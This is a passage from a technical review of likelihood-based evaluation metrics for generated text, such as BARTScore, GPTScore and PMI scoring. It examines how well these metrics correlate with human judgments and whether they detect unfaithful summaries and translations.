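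Dividing by the number of tokens removes this automatic penalty. *Neural Text Generation* (2017) notes that ranking by the mean is the same as ranking by the T-th root of the probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *MARS* (2024) points out that length-normalised scores don't form a probability distribution, and that they give a comma the same weight as a token that carries the main fact.

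Weighting every token equally creates a new bias. *LBR* (2026), a paper on recommending items with language models, reports that sums favour items with short names but that length normalisation can favour long ones. It describes earlier work that attributes the bias towards long names to "ghost tokens", which are nearly certain once the tokens before them are known. These tokens add almost nothing to the sum but count fully in the length.

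The same effect can raise the score of the false profit sentence. If its author adds ten tokens of boilerplate, each with a log-probability of −0.05, the sum falls slightly, from −7.7 to −8.2, but the mean rises from −0.77 to −0.41. The sentence is still false, but its mean score is now much closer to that of the correct version.

*Neural Text Generation* describes adding a fixed bonus for each token instead of dividing. This is a crude form of PMI. If every token had the same log-probability without the source, say −2, subtracting log p(h) would mean adding 2 per token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging may work for a related reason. Model vocabularies tend to consist of tokens of roughly similar frequency, so length is a rough measure of how improbable the wording is. But length cannot distinguish an ordinary sentence from an odd one of equal length, such as the last two in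 the table.

### Is the most probable text the best one?

Meister and colleagues argue that the quality of a text rises with its probability only up to a point. A text's negative log-probability can be read as the amount of information it carries. A text with far more information than usual is hard to follow, while one with far less is dull and generic. The information content of good text should therefore be close to the model's entropy, which is the average for texts drawn at random from the model.

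They tested this on stories and news summaries, with five people rating each text. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. The worst-rated stories tended to be too probable, even after dividing by length. The ratings mostly concerned general quality, so the study is better evidence about dullness than about false statements. Still, a metric that always scores more probable text higher cannot represent a relationship in which quality rises with probability and then falls.

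*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for answers to mathematical and common-sense questions. It recommends setting a minimum log-probability to filter out bad answers, rather than maximizing log-probability. Very improbable answers were usually wrong. Accepting only answers above −1.0 made the filter less accurate, but this doesn't prove that the most probable answers are worse, because a strict limit also lowers accuracy by rejecting many correct answers.

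Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, prove a related result about systems that generate text without any source. Developers often score such a system by the perplexity of its output under a fixed scoring model. Franca and Tong split the average negative log-probability into two parts:

average negative log-probability = entropy of the generator + divergence of the generator from the scoring model

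The divergence is zero if the generator produces each text exactly as often as the scoring model would. The entropy measures variety, and a generator can lower it by producing the same few texts repeatedly. A generator gets the best possible score by always printing the scoring model's most probable text, and it then scores higher than a perfect copy of the scoring model.

Their demonstration needed no trained generator. A program that cycled through the 400 most common tokens, beginning with a jumble of commas, "the", "to" and "of", reached a perplexity of 19.6. Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7, and real web text scored 17.1. Giving the scoring model a source text should make a meaningless list much less competitive, but the top score for each source still belongs to whatever text the model finds most probable.

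Training on human preferences adds a further complication, which Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. In the standard theory, such training turns a base model p into a model q with

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant

where r(y) is a reward that stands for human approval of text y, and β controls how far q may depart from p. Over a large sample of texts from q, the average of log q is almost fixed. The other two averages must then balance each other, so a batch with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the base model. Anyone who scores the output of a preference-trained system with its base model could thus find that the better batches score lower. The result concerns averages over batches, and reward isn't the same as faithfulness, but it contradicts the simple assumption that better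 text is more probable.

### Would a better scoring model solve the problem?

The false sentence scored higher in the example because "rose" had a log-probability of −5.0. A model that made better use of the source might give "rose" a much lower value. The false sentence would score below the odd true one if that value were under −9.3, or about 1 in 11,000. This is quite possible, since PRISM gave "Berlin" −10.34 when the reference had "Madrid". As models get better at using their input, the penalty d for a contradiction should grow, and some of these reversals should disappear.

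The required penalty also grows with sentence length. If both sentences had twenty tokens with the same typical probabilities as before, the log-probability of "rose" would have to fall below −18.3, which is a probability of about 1 in 90 million.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that probabilities contain information about meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a perfect model of human text would encode which sentences follow from which. Their proof assumes that writers try to be informative and brief and don't state things they believe to be false. Under these conditions, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

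p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

Here p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability of a text containing only x. The right side corrects for the effort of saying y, which is greater when, for example, y is long.

This supports likelihood metrics in principle, but not the plain score, because the test for entailment is a corrected ratio and the probability of y after x is only one part of it. An informative writer has little reason to state y after x if x already implies it, so a faithful statement may be an unlikely continuation of its source. A prompt that asks for a summary presumably reduces this problem, because summaries are supposed to repeat what the source says. Merrill and colleagues also doubted that the models of 2022 estimated the probabilities of rare sentences well enough for their test, though better models may have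 reduced this limitation.

Even a perfect model of human writing would still have some of this problem. It would give each summary a probability equal to how often people would write exactly that summary for that source. Odd but true sentences would remain improbable because people rarely write them, while false sentences would be only as improbable as human errors are. Such errors are common in some training data, such as the BBC reference summaries that Tam and colleagues had to correct. A model that imitated such summaries perfectly would give unsupported details a high probability.

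Wagner and Abend add that modern models are first trained to imitate text and then rewarded for giving good answers. The probabilities of such a model may reflect neither what people write nor what is true. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability in its answer, which is closer to prompting a model as a judge than to using a likelihood metric.

The decomposition implies that a high likelihood score cannot by itself establish that a text is faithful, whichever model produces the score. How often the score picks the wrong text depends partly on how heavily current models penalize the errors that real systems make, and partly on how much the competing texts differ in wording. Only experiments can measure these quantities. If all the systems in a comparison write in nearly the same style, the first term of the decomposition almost cancels out, and the plain score may rank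 their outputs about as well as PMI would.

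## Agreement with human ratings

BARTScore and GPTScore owe their reputation to studies of how well their scores correlate with human ratings. Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore with earlier metrics on 16 datasets of summaries, translations and sentences generated from structured data. The comparison covered 22 settings, each of which was one quality in one dataset or, for translation, one language pair. BARTScore agreed with human ratings better than the other metrics did in 16 of the 22 settings.

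Only four of the 22 settings measure faithfulness, which Yuan and colleagues call factuality. The count of settings where BARTScore came first also combines results from several versions of the metric. On SummEval alone, three versions came first across the four qualities, so a user choosing one version in advance should expect it to come first in somewhat fewer settings.

### One score, several qualities

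The table gives Spearman's coefficient for the four qualities in SummEval and Pearson's for two sets of factuality labels, QAGS-CNN and QAGS-XSum. The last two rows show versions of BARTScore that were trained further, one on news summaries and the other on summaries and then paraphrases.

| Metric | Coherence | Factuality | Fluency | Informativeness | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
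| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.338 | −0.008 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.576 | 0.024 |
| PRISM | 0.249 | 0.345 | 0.254 | 0.212 | 0.479 | 0.025 |
| BARTScore | 0.322 | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.264 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| BARTScore-CNN | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| BARTScore-CNN-Para | 0.424 | 0.401 | 0.378 | 0.313 | 0.680 | 0.074 |

On SummEval, BARTScore-CNN-Para correlates with human ratings at 0.401 for factuality and 0.378 for fluency, using the same score for both. For factuality, BERTScore reaches only 0.110, while PRISM reaches 0.345 even though it was designed for translation.

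These numbers suggest that BARTScore tracks more than fluency. If fluency were its only link to factuality, its correlation with factuality would be roughly its correlation with fluency (0.378) multiplied by the correlation between the fluency and factuality ratings. That second correlation can't exceed 1, so the product could be at most 0.378, and it would be much lower if the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The observed correlation with factuality is 0.401. This argument isn't conclusive, because noise in the fluency ratings lowers BARTScore's measured correlation with fluency. BARTScore could also be tracking some other property that tends to accompany factuality, such as copying from the article.

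SummEval also favours the fine-tuned versions, since its articles come from CNNDM, which supplied their training summaries. On Newsroom, which has summaries by seven systems, plain BARTScore did better than the fine-tuned versions, with correlations from 0.604 to 0.679. Yuan and colleagues note that the seven systems differ clearly in quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

Almost all of the added phrases, such as "in summary", improved agreement with human ratings of how much of the content a summary captured, but only a few improved agreement on factuality.

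### Near-copied and freely worded summaries

The QAGS annotators judged whether each sentence of a summary was correct given the article. QAGS-CNN has 235 summaries of CNNDM articles, and QAGS-XSum has 239 summaries of articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. BARTScore-CNN's correlation with their judgments is 0.735 on QAGS-CNN and 0.184 on QAGS-XSum. Plain BARTScore's falls from 0.661 to 0.009, or practically no correlation.

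The square of Pearson's coefficient is the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line fit to the metric's scores accounts for. For BARTScore-CNN, this is 54% on QAGS-CNN and 3% on QAGS-XSum. The QAGS-XSum coefficient of 0.184 is also imprecise because there are so few summaries. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.30.

CNNDM summaries are mostly extractive, repeating phrases or whole sentences from the article, while XSum summaries are abstractive, restating the content in new words.

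Suppose an article contains the sentence "The company's profit fell 12 percent in March, its finance director said." A near-copied summary reads "The company's profit fell 12 percent in March." A scoring model with the article in its input can predict these words with near certainty, so changing "fell" to "rose" clearly lowers the score. A freely worded summary might read "March was a poor month for the firm's earnings." The model can't predict most of these words, and replacing "poor" with "good" may hardly lower the score.

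Text copied from the article is usually faithful. In a collection of nearly copied summaries, departing from the article's wording lowers a summary's probability and can introduce errors, so likelihood and faithfulness are correlated. In XSum, every summary departs from the article's wording, and this correlation largely disappears.

Besides wording, the sets differ in which systems wrote the summaries. The XSum summaries all come from one system, a BART model fine-tuned on XSum. That system and BARTScore started from the same pre-trained model, so BARTScore may assign the system's errors as high a probability as the system did. The system may also have learned such errors from XSum's reference summaries. Tam and colleagues found that many of these contain unsupported details.

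Scoring models unrelated to BART didn't do much better. Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on the same XSum summaries, and their 19 models averaged a correlation of 0.202 with human ratings when the prompt included an instruction. The best result, 0.288, came from a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters. The two versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters reached 0.227 and 0.220, so greater size alone did not help.

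Other kinds of metric also agree less with human ratings on QAGS-XSum than on QAGS-CNN. In *DiffScore*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026) reran BARTScore alongside G-Eval, a prompted judge built on GPT-4. BARTScore's correlation fell from 0.714 on QAGS-CNN to 0.227 on QAGS-XSum, and G-Eval's fell from 0.613 to 0.208. AlignScore, a trained metric for factual consistency, fell from 0.578 to 0.190. The low correlations on XSum are therefore weak evidence of a defect specific to likelihood scoring, but they do show that BARTScore's high correlation on QAGS-CNN doesn't carry over to freely worded text.

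Yuan and colleagues' own check for bias seems to show the opposite, but it has little bearing on factual errors. They compared BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarisation systems with the human ranking, and the two agreed more closely on abstractive systems than on extractive ones. However, the human raters measured how much of the reference's content each summary covered, not whether the summary was correct. Extractive systems also copy whole sentences, so they differ mainly in which sentences they choose.

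### GPTScore by quality

Fu and colleagues say their study covers 37 datasets, but the appendix lists only nine. Most of the nine have human ratings for several qualities, and Fu and colleagues apparently counted each dataset once for every quality rated, which gives 37.

On SummEval, the 19 models given an instruction averaged 0.414 for consistency (faithfulness) and 0.372 for fluency. As with BARTScore, agreement was slightly higher on faithfulness than on fluency.

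The difference was larger in translation. Fu and colleagues used Chinese-to-English translations that people had rated separately for accuracy and fluency. With an instruction and worked examples in the prompt, GPTScore's average correlation was 0.297 with accuracy and 0.160 with fluency. A metric that measured little besides fluency should correlate more strongly with fluency than with accuracy, so this result counts against the simplest form of the claim that likelihood scores reward fluent writing regardless of meaning.

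But other kinds of metrics show the same gap between accuracy and fluency. ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.213 with accuracy and 0.017 with fluency. The figures were 0.261 and 0.082 for BERTScore, and 0.259 and 0.091 for PRISM. Since every metric agrees poorly with the fluency ratings, the most likely cause is the ratings themselves. For example, the translations may have differed little in fluency, or the raters may have applied the scale inconsistently. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about GPTScore than it first appears.

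The result also depends on which text the model was conditioned on, and Fu and colleagues describe this inconsistently. In the section on experimental settings, they write that they scored the translation given the source because the source is in another language, but that is a reason to avoid the source. In the results section, they treat translation evaluation as paraphrasing, and none of their translation prompts has a slot for a foreign source. They therefore almost certainly used the reference.

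As with PRISM, conditioning on a reference makes the task easier. GPTScore's prompts can also have the model score the reference given the hypothesis, which gives the hypothesis no built-in advantage for using common wording. The correlation with accuracy is good evidence for GPTScore as a reference-based metric, but it doesn't show how well the model would detect a mistranslation from the source alone.

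#### A reversal on conversations

For conversations, Fu and colleagues compared two GPT-3 models of the same size, text-davinci-001 and the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. On whole dialogues, the average correlation with human ratings over ten qualities was 0.543 for the older model and 0.135 for the newer one, whose correlation was negative for two of the ten. On single turns, the older model's lead was much smaller, 0.383 to 0.328. The paper's text attributes the larger gap to single turns and the smaller one to whole dialogues, but its table supports the figures above.

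This doesn't mean that feedback tuning always makes a model worse at scoring. Fu and colleagues found text-davinci-003 significantly better than text-davinci-001 at scoring summaries, and they leave the cause of the reversal open. The dialogue scores also come from the "Answer: Yes." template, so they don't show whether a probable reply is a good one.

### How a metric can agree with people and miss fluent errors

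A metric can correlate well with faithfulness without detecting any fluent errors. Suppose people check 100 summaries and find that 60 are fluent and faithful, 30 are garbled and false, and 10 are fluent and false. If a metric scores every fluent summary 1 and every garbled one 0, its Pearson correlation with faithfulness (1 for faithful, 0 for false) is 0.80, even though all ten fluent but false summaries get the top score. Among the 70 fluent summaries, every score is the same, so the scores don't separate faithful summaries from false ones.

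A high correlation with human ratings doesn't show which property produces the agreement. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because it can result from noisy ratings or from texts that barely differ.

A metric's agreement with human ratings can depend strongly on the collection used to test it. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) compared GRUEN, a metric of linguistic quality, with human ratings of relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the main ideas of its source. Across systems, the correlation was 0.59 on SummEval's news summaries, 0.32 on summaries of scientific papers and −0.37 on summaries of government reports, where systems with higher GRUEN scores tended to receive lower relevance ratings.

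Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, add that correlation is sensitive to ties and skewed ratings, and that it has no reference point for how well people agree with each other. Both problems matter for faithfulness because most texts in a collection may contain no error. In their data, people rated rewritten texts in ten languages for factual errors on a scale from 0 (none) to 4. The average rating was 0.58 overall and 0.07 in Korean, so a small number of bad texts determines most of the correlation.

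One study proposes fitting each metric's output to the human scale and then measuring how well it predicts ratings of new texts. The baseline to beat is always guessing the average rating, and the upper reference point is the agreement among human annotators. By plain correlation, prompted judges were clearly ahead of the other metrics on all four qualities. After fitting, simple word-overlap and embedding-based metrics matched the strongest judges on style. The study's 32 metrics don't include likelihood metrics, so the study shows only that the choice of measure can change which metrics look best.

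### Copying, length and perplexity as rival explanations

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested whether simple properties of a text could explain a metric's agreement with human ratings. They call a property a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the usual evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. For example, if half of the replies in a dialogue dataset were professionally written and half were ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would look like an excellent measure of reply quality.

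For summaries they used two measures of copying. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that also appear in the article, and density is the average length of the passages taken from it. They compared these with FactCC and DAE, two metrics trained to detect whether an article entails its summary. On SummEval, density agreed with the human faithfulness ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. Both metrics were also closer to density than to the human ratings:

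| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Part of this difference is expected, because human ratings contain noise and a count of copied words doesn't. Still, a correlation of 0.76 suggests that DAE depends heavily on copying or something closely tied to it.

For dialogue, Durmus and colleagues compared learned metrics with the length of a reply and its perplexity under GPT-2. They computed perplexity without the conversation, so it measures only how likely the reply is on its own and can't reflect whether it fits what the other speaker said. On TopicalChat, a dataset of conversations about set topics, a simple combination of perplexity and length agreed with human ratings significantly better than any of the learned metrics. On PersonaChat, USL-H, the best learned metric, had a correlation of 0.496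 with human ratings, and the combination came close. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H, whose correlation was only 0.094.

Durmus and colleagues then tested whether the faithfulness metrics could rank whole systems. For every pair among 16 summarisation systems, they checked whether a metric gave a higher score to the one that people had rated more faithful. They repeated the test on a group of abstractive but faithful systems, defined as those with a human score above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. Developers of good modern systems mostly need to compare systems like these.

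| Metric | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy within the abstractive, faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Some decline was inevitable because the systems in the group are close in quality, but that alone should push accuracy towards 50%, not down to 38%. The metrics apparently gave higher scores to the systems that copied more, while people found others in the group more faithful. The group is only part of a set of 16 systems, so these percentages are based on few pairs.

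The last row is a metric that Durmus and colleagues trained to ignore copying. One part of its network predicts whether a summary is faithful, and another predicts the summary's density from the same internal representation. During training, they reversed the learning signal from the second part so that the representation became less useful for predicting density. The metric's correlation with density was 0.28. Without the second part, the same network ranked only 27.7% of the pairs in the group correctly, so the adversarial training accounts for the improvement to 59.2%. That's still not very accurate, but the improvement shows that copying had caused some of the errors.

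Durmus and colleagues tested learned metrics, not BARTScore or GPTScore, so the 38% can't be used as an estimate for likelihood scoring. Their concern still applies to it, because copied text is highly predictable from its source. BARTScore's agreement with human ratings also falls from QAGS-CNN to QAGS-XSum, as one would expect if copying accounted for much of that agreement. However, when Yuan and colleagues kept only the best translation systems, BARTScore's correlation with human ratings declined less sharply than that of the other metrics. Those scores used references, though, and the test didn't separate accuracy from fluency.

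### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have repeated some of these comparisons, mostly with small or old scoring models. This is probably partly because few commercial services return the necessary log-probabilities.

Lai and colleagues ran both metrics on SummEval again, using GPT-2-large for GPTScore. The results were close to the original ones.

| Metric | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
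| BARTScore | 0.384 | 0.342 |
| GPTScore (GPT-2-large) | 0.386 | 0.324 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.412 | 0.486 |
| DiffScore | 0.477 | 0.382 |

On this dataset, at least, the prompted judge agreed with people more on fluency than on factuality, while the likelihood metrics agreed more on factuality.

DiffScore is Lai and colleagues' variant of likelihood scoring. It hides random tokens of the hypothesis and measures how well a model with 8 billion parameters restores them from the words on both sides. They credit its higher factuality figure to this two-sided context, but their model is also far larger than BART. When they tried the method on a different model, with 7 billion parameters, the scores were almost unrelated to human ratings until they fine-tuned that model. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of the method.

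The re-test also shows how much the set-up matters. On REALSumm, a dataset that measures how much of the reference's content a summary covers, Lai and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.109 across systems for GPTScore with GPT-2-large. Fu and colleagues had found a Spearman correlation of 0.396 within each article for the same model without an instruction.

Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, used Microsoft's phi-2 model to compute the perplexity of SummEval summaries given their articles. Of the features they tried, perplexity correlated best with human ratings of relevance and coherence, and also with the ratings of several GPT models. Most of the other features were simple, such as word counts, readability formulas and the similarity of two embeddings. The study supports likelihood as a general indicator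 of summary quality, but it didn't include factual consistency, so it doesn't test whether likelihood can detect fluent but wrong summaries.

Perplexity can also rank systems well when there is no source text. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reuses 3,240 human comparisons of texts from eight GPT-2 set-ups, which differ in model size and in how they choose the next token. A perplexity measure based on GPT-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the human rankings for both "makes sense" and "human-like", and 0.64 for "interesting". With only eight set-ups, a few changes of rank would alter these figures considerably. Because the texts had no source to contradict, a high correlation reflects how sensible and natural they seemed to readers, not whether they were true.

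## Can the score pick out the false text?

A metric can correlate well with human ratings and still miss every fluent error. A more direct test is to check whether false texts generated by real systems score lower than faithful ones. Likelihood scores do badly on some of these tests and surprisingly well on others.

### The Factual Inconsistency Benchmark

The Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB), which Tam and colleagues published in 2022, contains pairs of news summaries, one faithful to the article and one false. A model gets a pair right if, given the article, it scores the faithful summary higher.

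The faithful summaries are the reference summaries, corrected where necessary. About 30% of the references in the CNNDM part needed changes, compared with 90% in the XSum part. The false summaries contain errors that summarisation systems made on their own. For XSum, seven systems each summarised 500 articles in new words, and two annotators checked every summary. Only 376 of the 3,500 summaries were faithful, which left 3,124 false ones to pair with the references. For CNNDM, 15 systems built summaries by copying passages from the article. This part has only 457 pairs, from 96 articles.

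Tam and colleagues tested 23 scoring models from six families, with between 1 billion and 176 billion parameters. All of them date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures below describe a past generation of models. The benchmark's standard score is PMI per token, which subtracts the summary's log-probability without the article:

PMI per token = (1/m) Σₜ [log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, s) − log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)]

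The formula in the paper has the logarithm outside the sum. This is presumably a mistake, since the text describes an average over tokens.

With this score, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 72.4% of the XSum pairs right. GPT-J did best, at 75.4%, with only 6 billion parameters. Size made a modest difference within a family. OPT's accuracy rose from 69.7% at 1.3 billion parameters to 75.1% at 175 billion.

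Models whose training data included XSum did worse than the others. The larger of the two T0 models got 46.6% of the pairs right, slightly below chance. Tam and colleagues suspect that the unsupported details in XSum's references caused the poor results.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which system had written the false summary. BLOOM was right 92.7% of the time when the false summary came from a 560-million-parameter summariser in its own family, but only 59.6% of the time when it came from PEGASUS, a model designed for summarisation. Without the two easiest systems, BLOOM's overall accuracy would be about 65%.

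One article in the benchmark reports the unveiling of a statue of Frank Sidebottom, a comic character with a huge papier-mâché head, in the village of Timperley. The two summaries are:

- Faithful: "A statue of the character Frank Sidebottom has been unveiled in Timperley."
- False: "A statue of Timperley's character Frank Sidebottom has been unveiled at a Manchester museum."

BLOOM gave the false summary the higher score. The museum is invented, but it is a plausible place for a statue. In the examples Tam and colleagues examined, the false summaries that outscored the reference typically added new information like this instead of distorting something in the article.

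### True sentences that make a false summary

On the CNNDM pairs, BLOOM gave the faithful summary the higher score only 9.6% of the time (9.2% in the paper's detailed table). The false summaries in this part consist entirely of text from the article. Each sentence was true in its original place, but its meaning can change when a system takes it out of context.

For example, in one article, airline passenger Oliver Minatel said that a stranger in the seat behind had tried to choke him. A system copied a sentence about Minatel feeling something around his neck, then a later sentence in which "the man" kept trying to leave his seat. In the article, "the man" is the stranger, but the summary omits the sentences that make this clear, so "the man" appears to be Minatel.

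Copied passages score high because they are predictable. To test whether truth also affected the scores, Tam and colleagues paired the references with faithful extracts. BLOOM scored the reference higher in 10.8% of these pairs, almost the same share as when the extract was false. In both cases, it favoured copied text over a person's wording.

No pair in this part contains both a faithful and a false extract, so the 9.6% doesn't measure how well a likelihood score would separate the two. A developer comparing extractive systems would need that measurement.

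### Four versions of the score

Tam and colleagues compared four scores: log-likelihood and PMI, each summed and averaged over tokens. The table shows how often BLOOM gave the faithful reference a higher score than a competing text. In the last row, the competing text is also faithful, so neither choice is wrong and 50% would mean no overall preference.

| Competing text | Mean log-probability | Sum of log-probabilities | PMI (sum) | PMI per token |
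|---|---|---|---|---|
| False summary by a system, XSum | 32.1% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 72.4% |
| False extract, CNNDM | 1.8% | 16.6% | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Uncorrected reference, XSum | 26.5% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 84.9% |
| Reference altered by a program, XSum | 97.8% | 98.5% | 72.9% | 75.1% |
| Faithful summary by a system, XSum | 24.3% | 24.5% | 48.9% | 46.2% |

On the system-written XSum summaries, the mean log-probability (BARTScore's formula) was right 32.1% of the time with BLOOM and between 23.9% and 34.4% of the time across all 23 models, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

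A result this far below chance means that something other than truth was raising the scores of the false summaries. The last row suggests the cause was that summarisation systems write more predictable text than journalists do. Even when the system's summary was faithful, the reference got the higher mean log-probability only 24.3% of the time.

The figures for individual systems make this clearer. When the competing summary came from BART-large, the reference had the higher mean log-probability in 10.5% of pairs if that summary was faithful and in 8.5% if it was false, so truth made practically no difference. With PMI per token, the figures were 41.9% and 65.0%, so truth did make a difference. These figures are rough because BART-large wrote only 86 faithful summaries, but PEGASUS produced the same pattern (12.9% and 10.7% for the mean, 25.8% and 59.6% for PMI per token).

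PMI per token also did best on the uncorrected references, where journalists, not systems, made the errors. One original reference reports that a five-year-old girl was found with her dead father in a crashed car. The corrected version mentions only a girl in a crashed car, because the article doesn't support the rest. Most corrections delete something. This gives the sum of log-probabilities an unfair advantage, because it favours the shorter text whether or not the deleted words were false. Replacing the sum with the mean lowers accuracy from 70.6% to 26.5%.

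Plain likelihood did clearly better than PMI on references that a program had altered by negating a verb or swapping a name, date, number or pronoun. Tam and colleagues think that many of these altered sentences read badly and so get a low likelihood whatever their content. PMI subtracts the probability of the wording, which removes the penalty for bad grammar along with the advantage for smooth phrasing. The 98.5% in the table therefore partly reflects differences in grammar. The pairs also differ by only a word or two, which is the easiest case for plain likelihood.

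Plain likelihood, summed over tokens, also did better than PMI on the copied CNNDM summaries. With BLOOM, it scored 16.6% and PMI scored 9.2%. Tam and colleagues attribute this to PMI's stronger bias towards copied text. Neither score is usable on these pairs, though. The best result for any model and any of the four scores was 52.7%, from the smaller T0 model with summed likelihood.

### Systems that score their own mistakes

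The seven systems that wrote the false XSum summaries are language models, so Tam and colleagues also used them as scoring models. The models generally did worst on pairs that contained their own errors. With PMI per token, six of the seven got between 16.6% and 31.7% of these pairs right. With mean log-probability, none got more than 0.4% right.

The second result is almost unavoidable. Each system wrote its summaries by choosing the most probable token at every step, so its output was bound to score higher under its own probabilities than nearly anything a person would write. A system's own likelihood is therefore useless for choosing between its output and a human reference.

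Using a different scoring model helps only if it is different enough from the model that wrote the text. When BART-large scored false summaries written by PEGASUS, the mean log-probability was right in 3.0% of pairs. The two models have different designs, but both were fine-tuned on XSum and probably learned the same patterns from its reference summaries. This adds to the doubts about BARTScore's results on QAGS-XSum, where a related model wrote all the summaries.

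### Rank19: nearly as accurate as people

The strongest result in BARTScore's favour comes from Rank19, a collection of 373 triples that Falke and colleagues published in 2019. Each triple has a source sentence and two summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Yuan and colleagues found that BARTScore-CNN, the version fine-tuned on news summaries, scored the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of the triples. People chose correctly in 83.9%, which is one more triple.

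With so few triples, BARTScore-CNN's accuracy has a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way. BARTScore-CNN was still well ahead of BERTScore (71.3%) and of two metrics built to detect factual errors, FactCC (70.0%) and QAGS (72.1%).

The scoring formula is the same mean log-probability that did badly in FIB, so the difference must come from the texts and the scoring model. The source in Rank19 is a single sentence, which makes a contradiction easier to detect than in a full article. Both candidates are also short statements based on that sentence, so their wording can differ less. In FIB, a journalist wrote one summary and a system wrote the other, so style had a large influence on the score.

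Fine-tuning also mattered. Plain BARTScore got 68.4% of the triples right, 15 points less than BARTScore-CNN, which was fine-tuned on CNNDM summaries. In FIB, by contrast, the models trained on XSum summaries did worse than the rest. One possible reason is the quality of the training summaries, since Tam and colleagues had to correct far fewer references in CNNDM than in XSum.

The metric's accuracy fell to 78.8% after additional training on paraphrases, and to 79.6% when Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "in summary". A user who picked the version with the best results on translation would lose several points of accuracy in detecting factual errors.

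### Low probability as a warning sign in translation

In machine translation, researchers have used likelihood to flag suspect translations rather than to compare two texts. They look for outputs to which the translation system itself gave a low log-probability.

The main study is by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They use "hallucination" in a narrower sense than summarisation researchers do, for a translation that has become detached from its source. A wrong name or date doesn't count, because the system was at least trying to translate the right words. They distinguish three types:

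- A fully detached translation has nothing to do with the source. For a sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows to enjoy the view, the system wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- A strongly detached translation keeps a fragment of the content. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
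- An oscillatory translation repeats words or phrases over and over.

The first two types are mostly fluent, so they test whether a likelihood score can detect fluent text with the wrong meaning.

Guerreiro and colleagues trained a small German-English system and had it translate about 1.3 million sentences that weren't in its training data. Hallucinations are rare, so they used several detection methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators checked 3,415 of them. The translators judged 2,048 correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

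The mean log-probability per token was the best detector that needed no reference. It did about as well as COMET, which used the reference translation. The reference-free version of COMET did much worse. Guerreiro and colleagues found that adding this version as a filter would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had caught.

Log-probability did best on the detached translations. It found the fully detached ones easily, as did several other methods. On the strongly detached ones, it outperformed COMET with a reference. COMET was better at finding oscillatory translations. This fits how language models work, since a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has appeared several times.

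A translation with a low log-probability can still be correct, as were 33% of the 200 flagged this way. For each of the 200, the researchers generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used the reference-free COMET to choose the best one. The share of correct translations rose to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. Although log-probability was better than this COMET model at detecting severe errors, choosing among the alternatives by log-probability gave slightly worse results.

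The study may overstate how many hallucinations log-probability finds. Since the translators checked only suspicious translations, a fluent hallucination that no method had flagged would be missing from the data. The system was also small, with about 77 million parameters, and covered one language pair.

### Detached text and plausible details

These results mostly concern different kinds of error, so they conflict less than they appear to. In a translation detached from its source, many tokens are improbable given that source, whereas a wrong detail may involve only one improbable token.

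In the invented profit example, the mean log-probability was −0.29 for the true sentence, −0.77 for the false one and −1.2 for the true but oddly worded one. The source raises a detached sentence's probability little or not at all, so the sentence's mean should be close to −2.0, the value for conventional wording without a source. A user who flagged everything below −1.5 would catch the detached sentence but accept the other three, including the false one. Any threshold high enough to flag the false sentence would also flag the oddly worded true one.

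Guerreiro and colleagues' findings on less severe errors are consistent with this. A model trained to recognise replaced words was better at detecting mistranslated names than the other methods, including log-probability, but it was one of the worst at finding hallucinations.

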